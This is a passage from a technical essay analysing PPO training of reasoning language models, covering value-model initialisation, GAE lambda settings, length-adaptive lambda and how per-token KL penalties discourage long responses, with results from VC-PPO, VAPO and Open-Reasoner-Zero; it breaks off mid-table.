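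Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) came closer in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so that any failure to approach a perfect score would expose a fault in the training method. With a modified clipping rule, training was stable at lambda = 1 and unstable at 0.99. The value model was predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and when they restricted its output to that range, training at 0.99 became stable too. They measured reward, not response length, but the result fits the algebra well. Training with ordinary PPO clipping collapsed in the same test even at lambda = 1, so an inaccurate value model is not the only thing that can make a run fail.

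### The final reward fades before it reaches early tokens

The second fault is in the value model's training targets. When lambda is below 1, the final reward counts for less at tokens further from the end, just as it does in the policy's advantages. With lambda at 0.95, its weight a hundred tokens from the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and the value model's own predictions make up the rest of the target.

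This makes errors in the initial value model slow to correct. At a lambda of 0.95, each target depends on values about 20 tokens ahead on average. If a value model fit its targets perfectly in each round of training but learned about each position separately, accurate information would move back from the end at about 20 tokens per round. It would take around 50 rounds to reach a prefix 1,000 tokens from the end, and around 500 to reach one 10,000 tokens away. A real network generalises between positions and should be faster, but the policy changes in the meantime, and the collapse happens early.

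The usual diagnostic, explained variance, can also miss the fault. It measures how much of the variation in the targets the value model's predictions account for, with 1 being a perfect score. In the small test by Qi and colleagues, explained variance rose quickly towards 1 with a lambda of 0.99 in the targets, but the policy's training remained unstable. The value model was mostly predicting its own earlier output. The scores were more believable when explained variance was measured against the rewards that responses actually received.

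### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues correct the value model's starting point with value pretraining. They freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train only the value model, using the rewards those responses received as targets. These are the lambda = 1 targets, so they don't include the value model's own predictions. Once the value model has converged, they save it and start PPO with it. They report that this change alone stopped output length from collapsing.

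The loss during pretraining fell steeply at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the steep part as the value model adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow part as it learning which tokens help. They tested how much pretraining was useful by comparing models after 100 steps of PPO:

| Benchmark | 50 steps of value pretraining | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
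| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

The 32-attempt scores are the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces is a set of programming problems. Going from 50 to 100 steps improved every score, which supports the idea that the slow part matters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that 150 steps overfits the value model, but the evidence is weak because only the one-attempt AIME score fell by more than a rounding error, and AIME has just 30 problems a year.

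The other repair, Decoupled-GAE, uses separate lambdas for the value model and the policy. The value model's targets use lambda = 1, so the final reward reaches every prefix at full strength. The policy's advantages use a lambda below 1, with a recommended value of at least 0.95, because noise slows the policy's learning. The value model is thought to tolerate noise better because it fits an average by squared error.

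### What the paper's proof covers

Using two lambdas raises the question of whether it biases the policy's updates. Equation 8 of the VC-PPO paper is meant to settle this. It writes the advantage as a weighted average of n-step returns, minus the value predicted before the token. An n-step return is

$$G_n = r_t + \dots + r_{t+n-1} + V(s_{t+n}),$$

the rewards over the next $n$ tokens plus the value predicted after them. The proof then drops the subtracted $V(s_t)$, since it cancels in expectation, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that "an arbitrary value function" adds no further bias.

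The cancellation is correct, but only for the subtracted term. Each n-step return that stops before the end of the response still contains $V(s_{t+n})$, so these predictions remain in the final line of the equation. Schulman and colleagues had already proved that one may subtract any function of the earlier states and actions if the rest is an unbiased estimate of the reward to come. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that only the full return meets this condition for every value function, and that shorter returns give biased updates unless the value function is exact.

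A reasonable, narrower reading of the equation is that the lambda used to train a value model doesn't matter to the policy if the value model is accurate, so the value model can be trained at lambda = 1 while the policy uses 0.95. The broad reading, that an arbitrary value function is harmless at 0.95, contradicts the rest of the paper. If it were true, initialising the value model from a reward model would also be harmless, and value pretraining would be unnecessary.

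### What the VC-PPO scores support

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, Yuan and colleagues obtained these results:

| Run | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE" | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| Policy lambda 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
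| Policy lambda 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| Policy lambda 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| Policy lambda 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The last four rows all use lambda = 1 for the value model. At a context length of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. With 32 attempts, the gap was smaller, at 73.3 to 70.0. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA (49.4 to 48.8), and VC-PPO was slightly ahead on Codeforces (12.8 to 12.6). Most of the training problems were mathematical, so a gain limited to mathematics isn't surprising.

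The row "without Decoupled-GAE" is less informative than its name suggests. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those in the last row, where the policy and the value model both use lambda = 1, and only Codeforces differs. It appears to be the same run, or at least the same setting. If so, the final reward did not fade in that run at all, and the comparison can't show that fading does harm. What it does show is that, with a pretrained value model, a policy lambda slightly below 1 beat a lambda of exactly 1 by about 12 points on AIME. (Open-Reasoner-Zero, another project from 2025, disagrees about the best policy lambda.)

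The main VC-PPO row has a similar mismatch. The paper gives the policy's lambda as 0.95, but the scores almost match those in the row for 0.99. This matters little, because the two settings performed about equally well.

The paper also says that removing value pretraining caused a notable drop, but its results include no such run. The evidence for pretraining in VC-PPO is therefore plain PPO's score of 5.6 and the fact that response lengths stopped collapsing. If the "without Decoupled-GAE" run did use lambda = 1 throughout, it differs from plain PPO in both pretraining and lambda, so the improvement from 5.6 to 29.4 could come from either or both.

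With a policy lambda of 0.9, each advantage covers only about the next ten tokens, so in a response of thousands of tokens nearly all the training signal consists of small changes in the value model's predictions. The policy still scored 34.3 on AIME, close to GRPO's 35.8, and it scored 41.3 with a lambda of 0.95, where the signal is almost as local. DeepSeek may be right that it is difficult to predict value from partial reasoning, but the predictions must have been accurate enough here to train on.

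### VAPO and a lambda that depends on length

Yue and colleagues provide the comparisons missing from the VC-PPO paper. Their complete method scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and reached 60 to 61 in each of three repeated runs. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO with no value model, had scored 50 starting from the same base model.

Without value pretraining, the score was 11 and training collapsed in the same way as plain PPO. That run still had the other six changes, including separate lambdas, so a value target that kept the full reward did not correct a badly initialised value model in time. Without separate lambdas, the score was 33. Yue and colleagues attribute this drop to the fading reward, which implies that the value model's targets used a lambda below 1. This run therefore tests the second fault, unlike the VC-PPO row with the same name.

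Without the length-adaptive lambda, the score was 45. Removing any one of the other four changes instead lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. One of those changes was a loss that weights all tokens equally. Going back to averaging within each response lowered the score to 53, with no reported collapse. So if that averaging contributes to the collapse, it seems to do so only when the value model is also poor.

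The seven drops add up to 123 points, but the total gain over plain PPO was 55, so the changes evidently depend on one another. The 27-point drop without separate lambdas doesn't mean that they would add 27 points to another method.

The length-adaptive lambda applies only to the policy. Yue and colleagues argue that one fixed lambda can't suit both short and long responses, and set

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \times \text{length}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05 .$$

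Since an advantage looks about 1/(1 − lambda) tokens ahead, this window is always alpha times the length, or 5% of the response.

| Response length | Lambda | Window | Window at a fixed lambda of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.8 | 5 tokens (5%) | 20 tokens (20%) |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 50 tokens (5%) | 20 tokens (2%) |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 500 tokens (5%) | 20 tokens (0.2%) |

For responses under 400 tokens, the formula gives a lambda below 0.95, so the policy relies more on the value model than before. For long responses, it relies on value predictions much further ahead. If a 10,000-token response corrects an error 300 tokens after making it, the jump in value at the correction now counts toward the erroneous token's advantage with a weight of about 0.55, compared with about two ten-millionths at a lambda of 0.95.

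Even with this formula, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens. Yue and colleagues motivate the formula by noting that $0.95^{100}$ is effectively zero, but with alpha at 0.05 the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, however long the response is. The weight exceeds 1% only in roughly the last quarter of the text. The training signal for earlier tokens still comes from the value model's predictions, so the formula can help only if those predictions are good.

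Yue and colleagues also say that a fixed lambda may be unsuitable even with a perfect value model. Noise can make it unsuitable, but bias cannot, since Bai and colleagues prove that with exact values any fixed lambda gives the right expected update. Bai and colleagues add that this guarantee is lost when lambda depends on the response's length. The length depends on later tokens, so the weight on a later TD error may be correlated with the error itself. For example, if failed responses tend to run long, their late drops in value get more weight than the late gains in shorter, successful ones. The derivation does not establish the size of this effect, but a length-dependent lambda adds a link between length and the training signal that an accurate value model would not remove.

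### Later use and partial replication

*VAPO* is only a weak replication of VC-PPO, because the two papers share authors and a base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, repeats both diagnoses without testing them. Independent tests came in 2026 and support the repairs to different degrees.

There is good evidence for using lambda = 1 in the value targets. Qi and colleagues kept the policy's lambda at 0.99 and changed only the value model's, from 0.99 to 1, which made training faster and more stable. This is the cleanest test of the second fault, although it used a small model and a small set of problems. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, adopted the same target, along with larger-scale value pretraining and a length-adaptive lambda. Their method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so ByteDance's repairs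 are used well beyond the original experiments.

The evidence on value pretraining is more mixed. Hou and colleagues call the untrained value model a major bottleneck. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up in their small test, though they used a short one in their larger runs. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without value pretraining. They initialised the value model from the policy and gave it only ten steps of warm-up. When the policy began to learn, the value model's explained variance was about −3, far worse than always guessing the average. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 9.9 points lower on AIME than with GRPO after 100 steps and 11.1 points lower after 200, but only 1.7 points lower after 500.

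The run started slowly but did not collapse, even though the value model predicted very poorly at first. Unlike in ByteDance's runs, the value model was copied from the policy, so it had no learned tendency to score unfinished text low, and the policy's lambda was much closer to 1. These differences could explain why the run did not collapse. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the value model, but the timing only partly supports this, because on mathematics the run fell behind GRPO after about step 50, when explained variance had already turned positive.

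They also found an alternative to pretraining, in which the policy first learns from GRPO's group comparisons while the value model trains alongside it, then switches to learning from the value model. In the mathematics run, the switch happened at step 142. The model was 17.3 points ahead of the version without such a start after 100 steps, and 5.1 points ahead after 500.

Later users of the length-adaptive lambda kept the formula but set alpha well above ByteDance's 0.05. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) used 0.2 in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, a Tencent study, and the others used even higher values.

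| Alpha | Window, as a share of the response | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.000000002 | Yue and colleagues |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.007 | Gong and colleagues |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.08 | Qi and colleagues |
| 1.5 | 150% | 0.51 | Hou and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |

At 1.5, about half of the final reward reaches the first token, and an error in the value model does correspondingly less damage. It is hard to say how much the adaptation itself contributes. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with pretrained value models and averaged 38.89 over four mathematics benchmarks with the adaptive lambda and 38.76 with lambda fixed at 1, which is effectively a tie. Qi and colleagues saw a larger difference in a small test. Training with lambda = 0.99 was fastest but then lost accuracy on new problems, lambda = 1 was slower but steadier, and the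 adaptive version fell in between. The 15-point gain in *VAPO* probably came from no longer using a fixed lambda of 0.95 on very long responses, and a fixed value closer to 1 might have done nearly as well.

ByteDance's repairs have not made PPO reliably stable either. Hou and colleagues ran VAPO in asynchronous training, where the policy is updated while it is still writing responses, and it collapsed after about 90 steps. They attribute the collapse to tokens written by outdated versions of the policy. Ordinary GRPO also collapsed in this setting, so the value model may have contributed little. Qi and colleagues report stronger evidence that the repairs are insufficient. Their baseline combined separate lambdas, targets from actual rewards and a length-adaptive lambda, after a 15-step warm-up of the value model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, it stopped improving on AIME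 2025 after the first 100 steps. It kept improving when they limited the value model's predictions to the possible range of rewards and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. ByteDance's longer pretraining of the value model might have kept the predictions in range, but it would not stop the rescaling from magnifying the remaining errors as the policy improves and the true advantages shrink.

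## How a KL charge at every token becomes a price on length

ByteDance's first runs collapsed with beta set to 0, so responses can shrink without a KL penalty. The penalty can also shorten them, because it changes the total reward that training maximises. Errors in the value model instead distort PPO's estimate of how good a token was. A perfect value model would not remove the penalty's effect, because it would predict the penalties along with the rest of the reward.

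### Adding up the penalties

Write $k_t$ for the log-ratio at token $t$, which PPO multiplies by beta to get the penalty, and $y$ for the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratios add up to a single log-ratio for the response:

$$k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_T = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

Now average over the responses that the policy might write. The right-hand side becomes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. On the left, each $k_t$ averages to the KL divergence at its own prefix. The expected total penalty is therefore

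$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Tang and Munos (2025) build on the same identity in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the per-token and whole-response views agree when gamma is 1. No term in the sum is negative, so adding tokens cannot lower the expected total.

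Suppose the policy's KL divergence from the reference model averages 0.01 nats per token (nats are the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). That is a small change, about enough to shift a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 57–43. The table shows the resulting penalty with beta at 0.05, as in OpenAI's summarisation work, and at 0.001, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

| Response length | Total drift | Penalty at beta = 0.05 | Penalty at beta = 0.001 |
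|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2 nats | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 nats | 5 | 0.1 |

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the KL averages 0.01 per token, then at a beta of 0.05 a correct response of 10,000 tokens totals −4, while a wrong one of 200 tokens totals −0.1. The penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct answer at 2,000 tokens, or at 100,000 tokens if beta is 0.001.

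The same arithmetic may explain why the effect mattered little in early RLHF. At InstructGPT's beta and maximum length, this much drift would have reduced the reward by at most 0.2, which is small compared with a reward model's scores.

### When longer responses do not cost more

The KL penalty grows with response length only because the policy's drift from the reference accumulates across tokens. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and a 10,000-token response incurs no more penalty than a ten-token one. The KL penalty is therefore unlikely to cause a collapse in the first few steps, when a badly initialised value model does the most harm. Even late in training, long stretches of routine algebra add almost no penalty if both models are nearly certain of each next token.

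A short response can also incur a large KL penalty. Suppose that at some point in a response, the reference policy would stop with probability 0.001, but the trained policy has learned to stop with probability 0.9. The end marker then has a log-ratio of log 900, or 6.8 nats, which adds as much to the penalty as 680 tokens at the drift assumed above. The KL penalty therefore somewhat discourages length collapse if the reference policy normally reasons at length.

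The sum is also non-negative only on average. A single token's penalty can be negative, as it was for "is" in the 6 times 7 example. A whole response's total can also be negative, and one long response may have a smaller total penalty than one short one, so the penalty on length emerges over many samples.

The most important limit concerns the policy that training would reach if it maximised reward minus penalty exactly. Tang and Munos give its form:

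$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} .$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(y) - C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, state this as a proposition: at the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response to a prompt. Two correct responses therefore incur the same total penalty, whatever their lengths.

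For example, suppose the reference policy solves a problem half the time, the reward is 1 or 0, and beta is 0.05. The optimal policy makes each correct response almost exactly twice as likely and almost never produces a wrong one. The log-ratio of a correct response is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so its penalty is 0.035. The penalty is the same at 200 tokens and at 10,000, because the longer response drifts less per token. If the reference solves a problem only 1% of the time, the average drift at the optimum can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats.

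So the 100 nats in the table could not occur at the optimum for either problem. Nearly all of that drift would be changes that don't improve the success rate. Real training produces such changes because one network has to serve every prompt, its updates come from noisy samples, and training stops before it converges. A longer response has more tokens on which this useless drift can accumulate, which is why the KL charge penalises length.

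Training can reduce this part of the penalty by restoring thousands of token probabilities to their old values or by making responses shorter. Shortening responses may well be easier to learn, because a single choice to stop rather than continue avoids all of the later penalty.

### A reward for length to offset the penalty

In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (February 2025), Ye, Pham and colleagues identified the length effect and tried to offset it. They trained with PPO, using a lambda of 0.95 and including the KL penalty in the reward. They wrote out the expected total reward and observed that the penalty gives longer responses less reward and "could prevent the model from learning to produce long reasoning responses".

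Their solution was an exploration reward that ignores whether the answer is right. The final reward became

$$0.8 \times [\text{answer correct}] + 0.2 \times R_{\text{ex}}, \qquad R_{\text{ex}} = -\frac{C}{T},$$

where the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of tokens and $C$ is a positive constant. Longer responses get a less negative $R_{\text{ex}}$.

This bonus has a different shape from the penalty it is meant to offset. It levels off as responses grow, whereas the expected KL penalty keeps rising in proportion to length if drift per token stays constant. One more token adds about $0.2\,C/T^2$ to the reward and costs beta times the drift per token, $d$. The two balance at

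$$T = \sqrt{\frac{0.2\,C}{\beta\, d}} .$$

With an invented $C$ of 1,000 and a drift of 0.01 nats per token, that length is about 630 tokens at a beta of 0.05 and about 4,500 at 0.001. Beyond that length, extra tokens increase the net reward only if they raise the success rate. The bonus therefore helps most in getting short responses to grow.

Ye and colleagues first tracked response length alone. When they rewarded only correct answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses on MATH did not get longer. With the length reward, its responses grew, and it also began to check its work and go back over mistakes. In one solution, it derived two conflicting expressions for the same length, found that they would give a rectangle zero area, and searched the earlier steps for the error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses grew on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone, but on coding they grew only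 with the length reward.

The result for Qwen on mathematics shows that responses can grow despite a KL penalty in the reward, as they also did in some RLHF runs. The other results fit the KL explanation but can't confirm it, since rewarding length should lengthen responses whatever had kept them short. These runs also used a lambda of 0.95, so the value model could have kept responses short too. A direct test would remove only the KL penalty, which is closer to what Open-Reasoner-Zero later did.

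Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 918 older AIME problems with the length reward, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or from four of the 30 problems to seven. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose less, from 81.6% to 83.2%. Both comparisons are with the model before this training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the length reward and how much from ordinary PPO.

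In many cases, models rewarded for length learned to get the bonus by repeating themselves. Ye and colleagues therefore also tried a different exploration reward, in which GPT-4o rated the effort and creativity of each response. They used this reward when testing the accuracy of the 8B Llama model. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces had already raised the model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 70.2%, and PPO with the GPT-4o reward raised it to 73.4%.

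*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares training with and without a KL penalty more directly, though with an unusual reward based on the entropy of the model's own token probabilities instead of correct answers. Responses grew to the maximum length without the penalty and collapsed to short ones with it, as the arithmetic predicts, but final accuracy was no better. Runs that varied the sampling temperature also ended in short responses, so the KL penalty was not the only possible cause of that failure.

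### DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero

The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* raises the same concern about PPO. Reinforcement learning maximises cumulative reward, so PPO's per-token KL penalty adds up over the response. DeepSeek thinks this may implicitly penalise length and keep responses from growing, but it did not isolate the effect in an experiment.

DeepSeek avoided most of the potential problem in R1-Zero by adding the KL penalty to the loss, setting beta to 0.001, and replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so it used 26 successive reference policies.

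Each replacement of the reference model resets the measured KL divergence to zero. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two models, so a policy that moved steadily in one direction would have about four times as much divergence per token after 800 steps as after 400. Replacing the reference prevents that build-up. DeepSeek's own reason was more general. A policy can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and DeepSeek wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping training stable.

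The small beta alone would not have removed the penalty on length. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens at first and to 65,536 after step 8,200. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, a KL penalty in the reward would have subtracted 0.33 at the first limit and 0.66 at the second, even with beta at 0.001. With beta at 0.05, it would have subtracted about 16 and 33. R1-Zero's responses did grow to thousands of tokens, but DeepSeek used all three settings together and had no value model, so we can't tell from the growth which of these choices mattered.

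### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss sounds like bookkeeping, but it removes the part that puts a price on length. Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\left(k_t + \sum_{l>t} k_l\right)\right].$$

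The first term in the brackets is the token's own log-ratio, and the second is the sum of the log-ratios of all later tokens. The second term is needed because choosing a token also determines which prefixes come next, and how many. If "Wait" leads to another 1,000 tokens, this term makes "Wait" less likely in proportion to their total drift.

When the KL penalty is in the reward and lambda is 1, PPO includes both terms, because a token's advantage includes every later reward. When the penalty is in the loss, training differentiates each token's penalty while treating its prefix as fixed, so it captures at most the first term. The loss penalty pulls each of the 1,000 later tokens back towards the reference model, but it doesn't discourage the "Wait" that led to them.

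GRPO's usual loss further weakens the link to length by averaging the penalty over each response's tokens. In Yao and colleagues' formulation, a response with a drift of 0.01 nats per token contributes 0.01 before scaling by beta, whether it has 200 tokens or 10,000. Lambert describes including the KL penalty in the loss as the standard implementation of GRPO but notes that other versions exist, so knowing that a run used GRPO isn't enough to tell where the penalty was applied.

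GRPO also uses a different formula for the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares how strongly each version pulls on a response. PPO's penalty in the reward gives the exact pull, which is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GRPO's is proportional to $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which is nearly the same when the two probabilities are close. If a response has become nine times as likely as under the reference, the exact value is 2.2 and GRPO's is 0.89. If it has become nine times less likely, the values are −2.2 and −8. GRPO therefore does little to restrain responses that have become much more likely and reacts sharply to those that have become much less likely.

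Liu and colleagues also prove that a different loss, half the squared log-ratio, has the same expected gradient as KL in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as one action. If training applies that loss token by token, as is common, the gradient again lacks the term for later tokens. Tang and Munos argue more generally that even a token-level loss that is exact for each token gives only part of the gradient for the response.

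The missing term seems to matter more in practice when the policy has drifted further. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with beta at 0.001, GRPO's estimator and a correct token-level one gave about the same reward for a given amount of drift. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, where the KL divergence starts large, and gradients that included the later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the token-level losses did. Long reasoning runs may come to resemble the second case, since the policy trains for thousands of steps.

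Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that putting KL in the reward gave better models than putting GRPO's version in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with beta between 0.05 and 1. At 0.05, KL in the reward improved Qwen's performance by 6% in relative terms on mathematics and by 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Raising beta lowered performance whether KL was in the reward or the loss.

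These results have limited relevance to long reasoning because the main runs limited responses to 1,024 tokens. With a drift of 0.01 nats per token and a beta of 0.05, the total penalty is about 0.5 for a response of that length, which is noticeable, but about 5 for a response of 10,000 tokens. Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a beta of 0.1, and it did best with no KL penalty. That result is consistent with the KL term penalising length, but also with the simpler explanation that a strong penalty slows any kind of learning.

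Training with KL in the reward was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but it collapsed in every model that Yao and colleagues tested. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which Shah and colleagues did not do in their main runs. Suppose a group has four correct responses, with total drifts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 nats. Without a penalty, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. If training first subtracts beta times the drift from each reward, the advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive beta, because beta cancels in the division. Even a negligible penalty therefore produces large advantages that favour the response with the least drift, which will often be the shortest. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to a distortion of the group's mean and standard deviation.

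They propose adding the later tokens' penalties after the group comparison, so that the division doesn't affect them. This restores the term that puts a price on length. Their results on AIME 2024, as the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, were:

| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | KL in the reward | Later penalties added after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 25.8 | 27.2 | collapse | 27.0 |
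| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4 | 46.5 | collapse | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 53.1 | 51.3 | collapse | 63.9 |

The largest model did much better with the later penalties than without any KL, and the 4B model did better with KL in the loss. A KL penalty that grows with length evidently doesn't have to prevent a model from learning to reason. The penalty is small when the policy stays close to its reference, and Yao and colleagues found less drift in the largest model with their method.

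In one of their smaller experiments, Yao and colleagues nearly removed the extra KL penalty on long responses. They used a version of the penalty that is never negative, so every later token adds to the total. They then subtracted the average drift per token multiplied by the number of tokens remaining, so that a long response with average drift incurs no extra penalty and only above-average drift counts. This correction should have helped if the penalty on length had been holding the model back, but it lowered the 1.7B model's scores on five of six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the average was too coarse. The test also measured accuracy at one model size, so it is only modest evidence that the penalty on length was harmless there.

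### Both faults in one example

The two faults can interact in PPO because the value model has to predict future KL penalties as well as the final reward. The numbers below are illustrative.

The policy is partway through a solution and can either state its answer or first write "Wait" and check its work. Checking adds 1,000 tokens and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. A correct answer earns 1, and the drift is again 0.01 nats per token, so the extra text adds 10 nats. The true gain from writing "Wait" is

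$$0.2 - 10\beta .$$

The gain from checking is zero when beta is 0.02. When beta is 0.05, the gain is −0.3, so the policy should stop and answer. When beta is 0.001, the gain is +0.19, so the policy should check.

Now suppose the value model has learned that "Wait" means another 1,000 tokens, but not that it improves the odds of a correct answer. After "Wait", its prediction drops by 10 beta, the expected KL penalty on the extra text. As the policy writes that text, the actual penalties match the predicted ones, so the TD errors average zero until the end, when the final reward is on average 0.2 higher than predicted. At a lambda of 0.95, the advantage estimate for "Wait" weights that last error by $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

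| Beta | True gain from "Wait" | Expected signal, lambda = 0.95 | Expected signal, lambda = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.001 | +0.19 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

Each signal is the advantage of "Wait" minus the advantage of answering at once. With a lambda of 0.95 and a beta of 0.001, the signal is −0.01, so training discourages a step that is worth 0.19. Noise can hide a signal this small, and most of the harm comes from losing the +0.19. In the earlier example, the badly initialised value model put continuing at a disadvantage of 0.8 with no KL penalty.

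At a lambda of 1, the value model's prediction after "Wait" cancels out of the sum, and the expected signal equals the true gain in every row. In the last row, training correctly discourages "Wait" given this reward, because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the benefit of checking. Changing that would require a smaller penalty, or one that does not accumulate over later tokens, rather than a better value model or a higher lambda.

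The assumption about the value model is deliberately extreme, since a gain of 0.2 should be easier to learn than a penalty of 0.01. But "Wait" reliably precedes more text, while its link with success is less clear because frequent backtracking is often a sign of difficulty. A low lambda in the value model's own targets adds to the problem, because nearby penalties then affect its predictions more easily than the distant final reward does.

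An imperfect value model could still give credit to a check that finds an error quickly, provided the predicted chance of success rises when the correction appears in the text. With beta at 0.001 and lambda at 0.95, the signal for "Wait" turns positive if that prediction rises by the full 0.2 within about 58 tokens. With lambda at 0.99, the rise can take almost 300 tokens.

The opposite mistake can occur if the value model has learned neither the gain nor the extra length. A lambda of 0.95 then passes on only about 20 tokens' worth of the later penalties. With beta at 0.05, the signal for "Wait" is about −0.01, although the true gain is −0.3. At a low lambda, even the length penalty reaches the policy mainly through the value model. An experiment that changes only beta can therefore give different results depending on lambda and on how well the value model predicts the penalties.

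## Open-Reasoner-Zero: plain PPO grows long responses once lambda is 1 and KL is removed

Setting lambda to 1 and beta to 0 should avoid both problems, because the value model's errors then cancel on average and no penalty builds up with length. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at StepFun and Tsinghua University trained models this way in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, first published in March 2025, the same month as VC-PPO. Their models' responses grew to thousands of tokens without value pretraining, separate lambdas or ByteDance's other fixes.

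### The recipe

Hu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them first. The training set had about 57,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. A verifier gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 for anything else. They set both gamma and lambda to 1 and used no KL penalty in the reward or the loss.

The value model started as a copy of the base model with a random output layer, so it had not already learned to score unfinished text low. At lambda = 1, its training target at every prefix is the final reward $R$, and each token's advantage is $R - V(s_t)$.

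Each training step sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, 8,192 in total, then updated the policy once and the value model twelve times. Because the policy is updated only once, it is still identical to the policy that generated the responses when the gradient is computed. The ratio $\rho_t$ is therefore 1 for every token, and PPO's clipping has no effect. The policy update is then the basic policy gradient with a learned baseline, a method that predates PPO.

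That may be part of why training was stable. Qi and colleagues updated the policy four times per batch in their small test. PPO collapsed there even at lambda = 1, but a different clipping rule prevented the collapse.

### Growth in length and accuracy

Reward and response length rose steadily at all four sizes. The 32B model's average length fluctuated noticeably, but its reward kept growing. The table compares the final models with DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained by applying the R1-Zero method to the same 32B base model.

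| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
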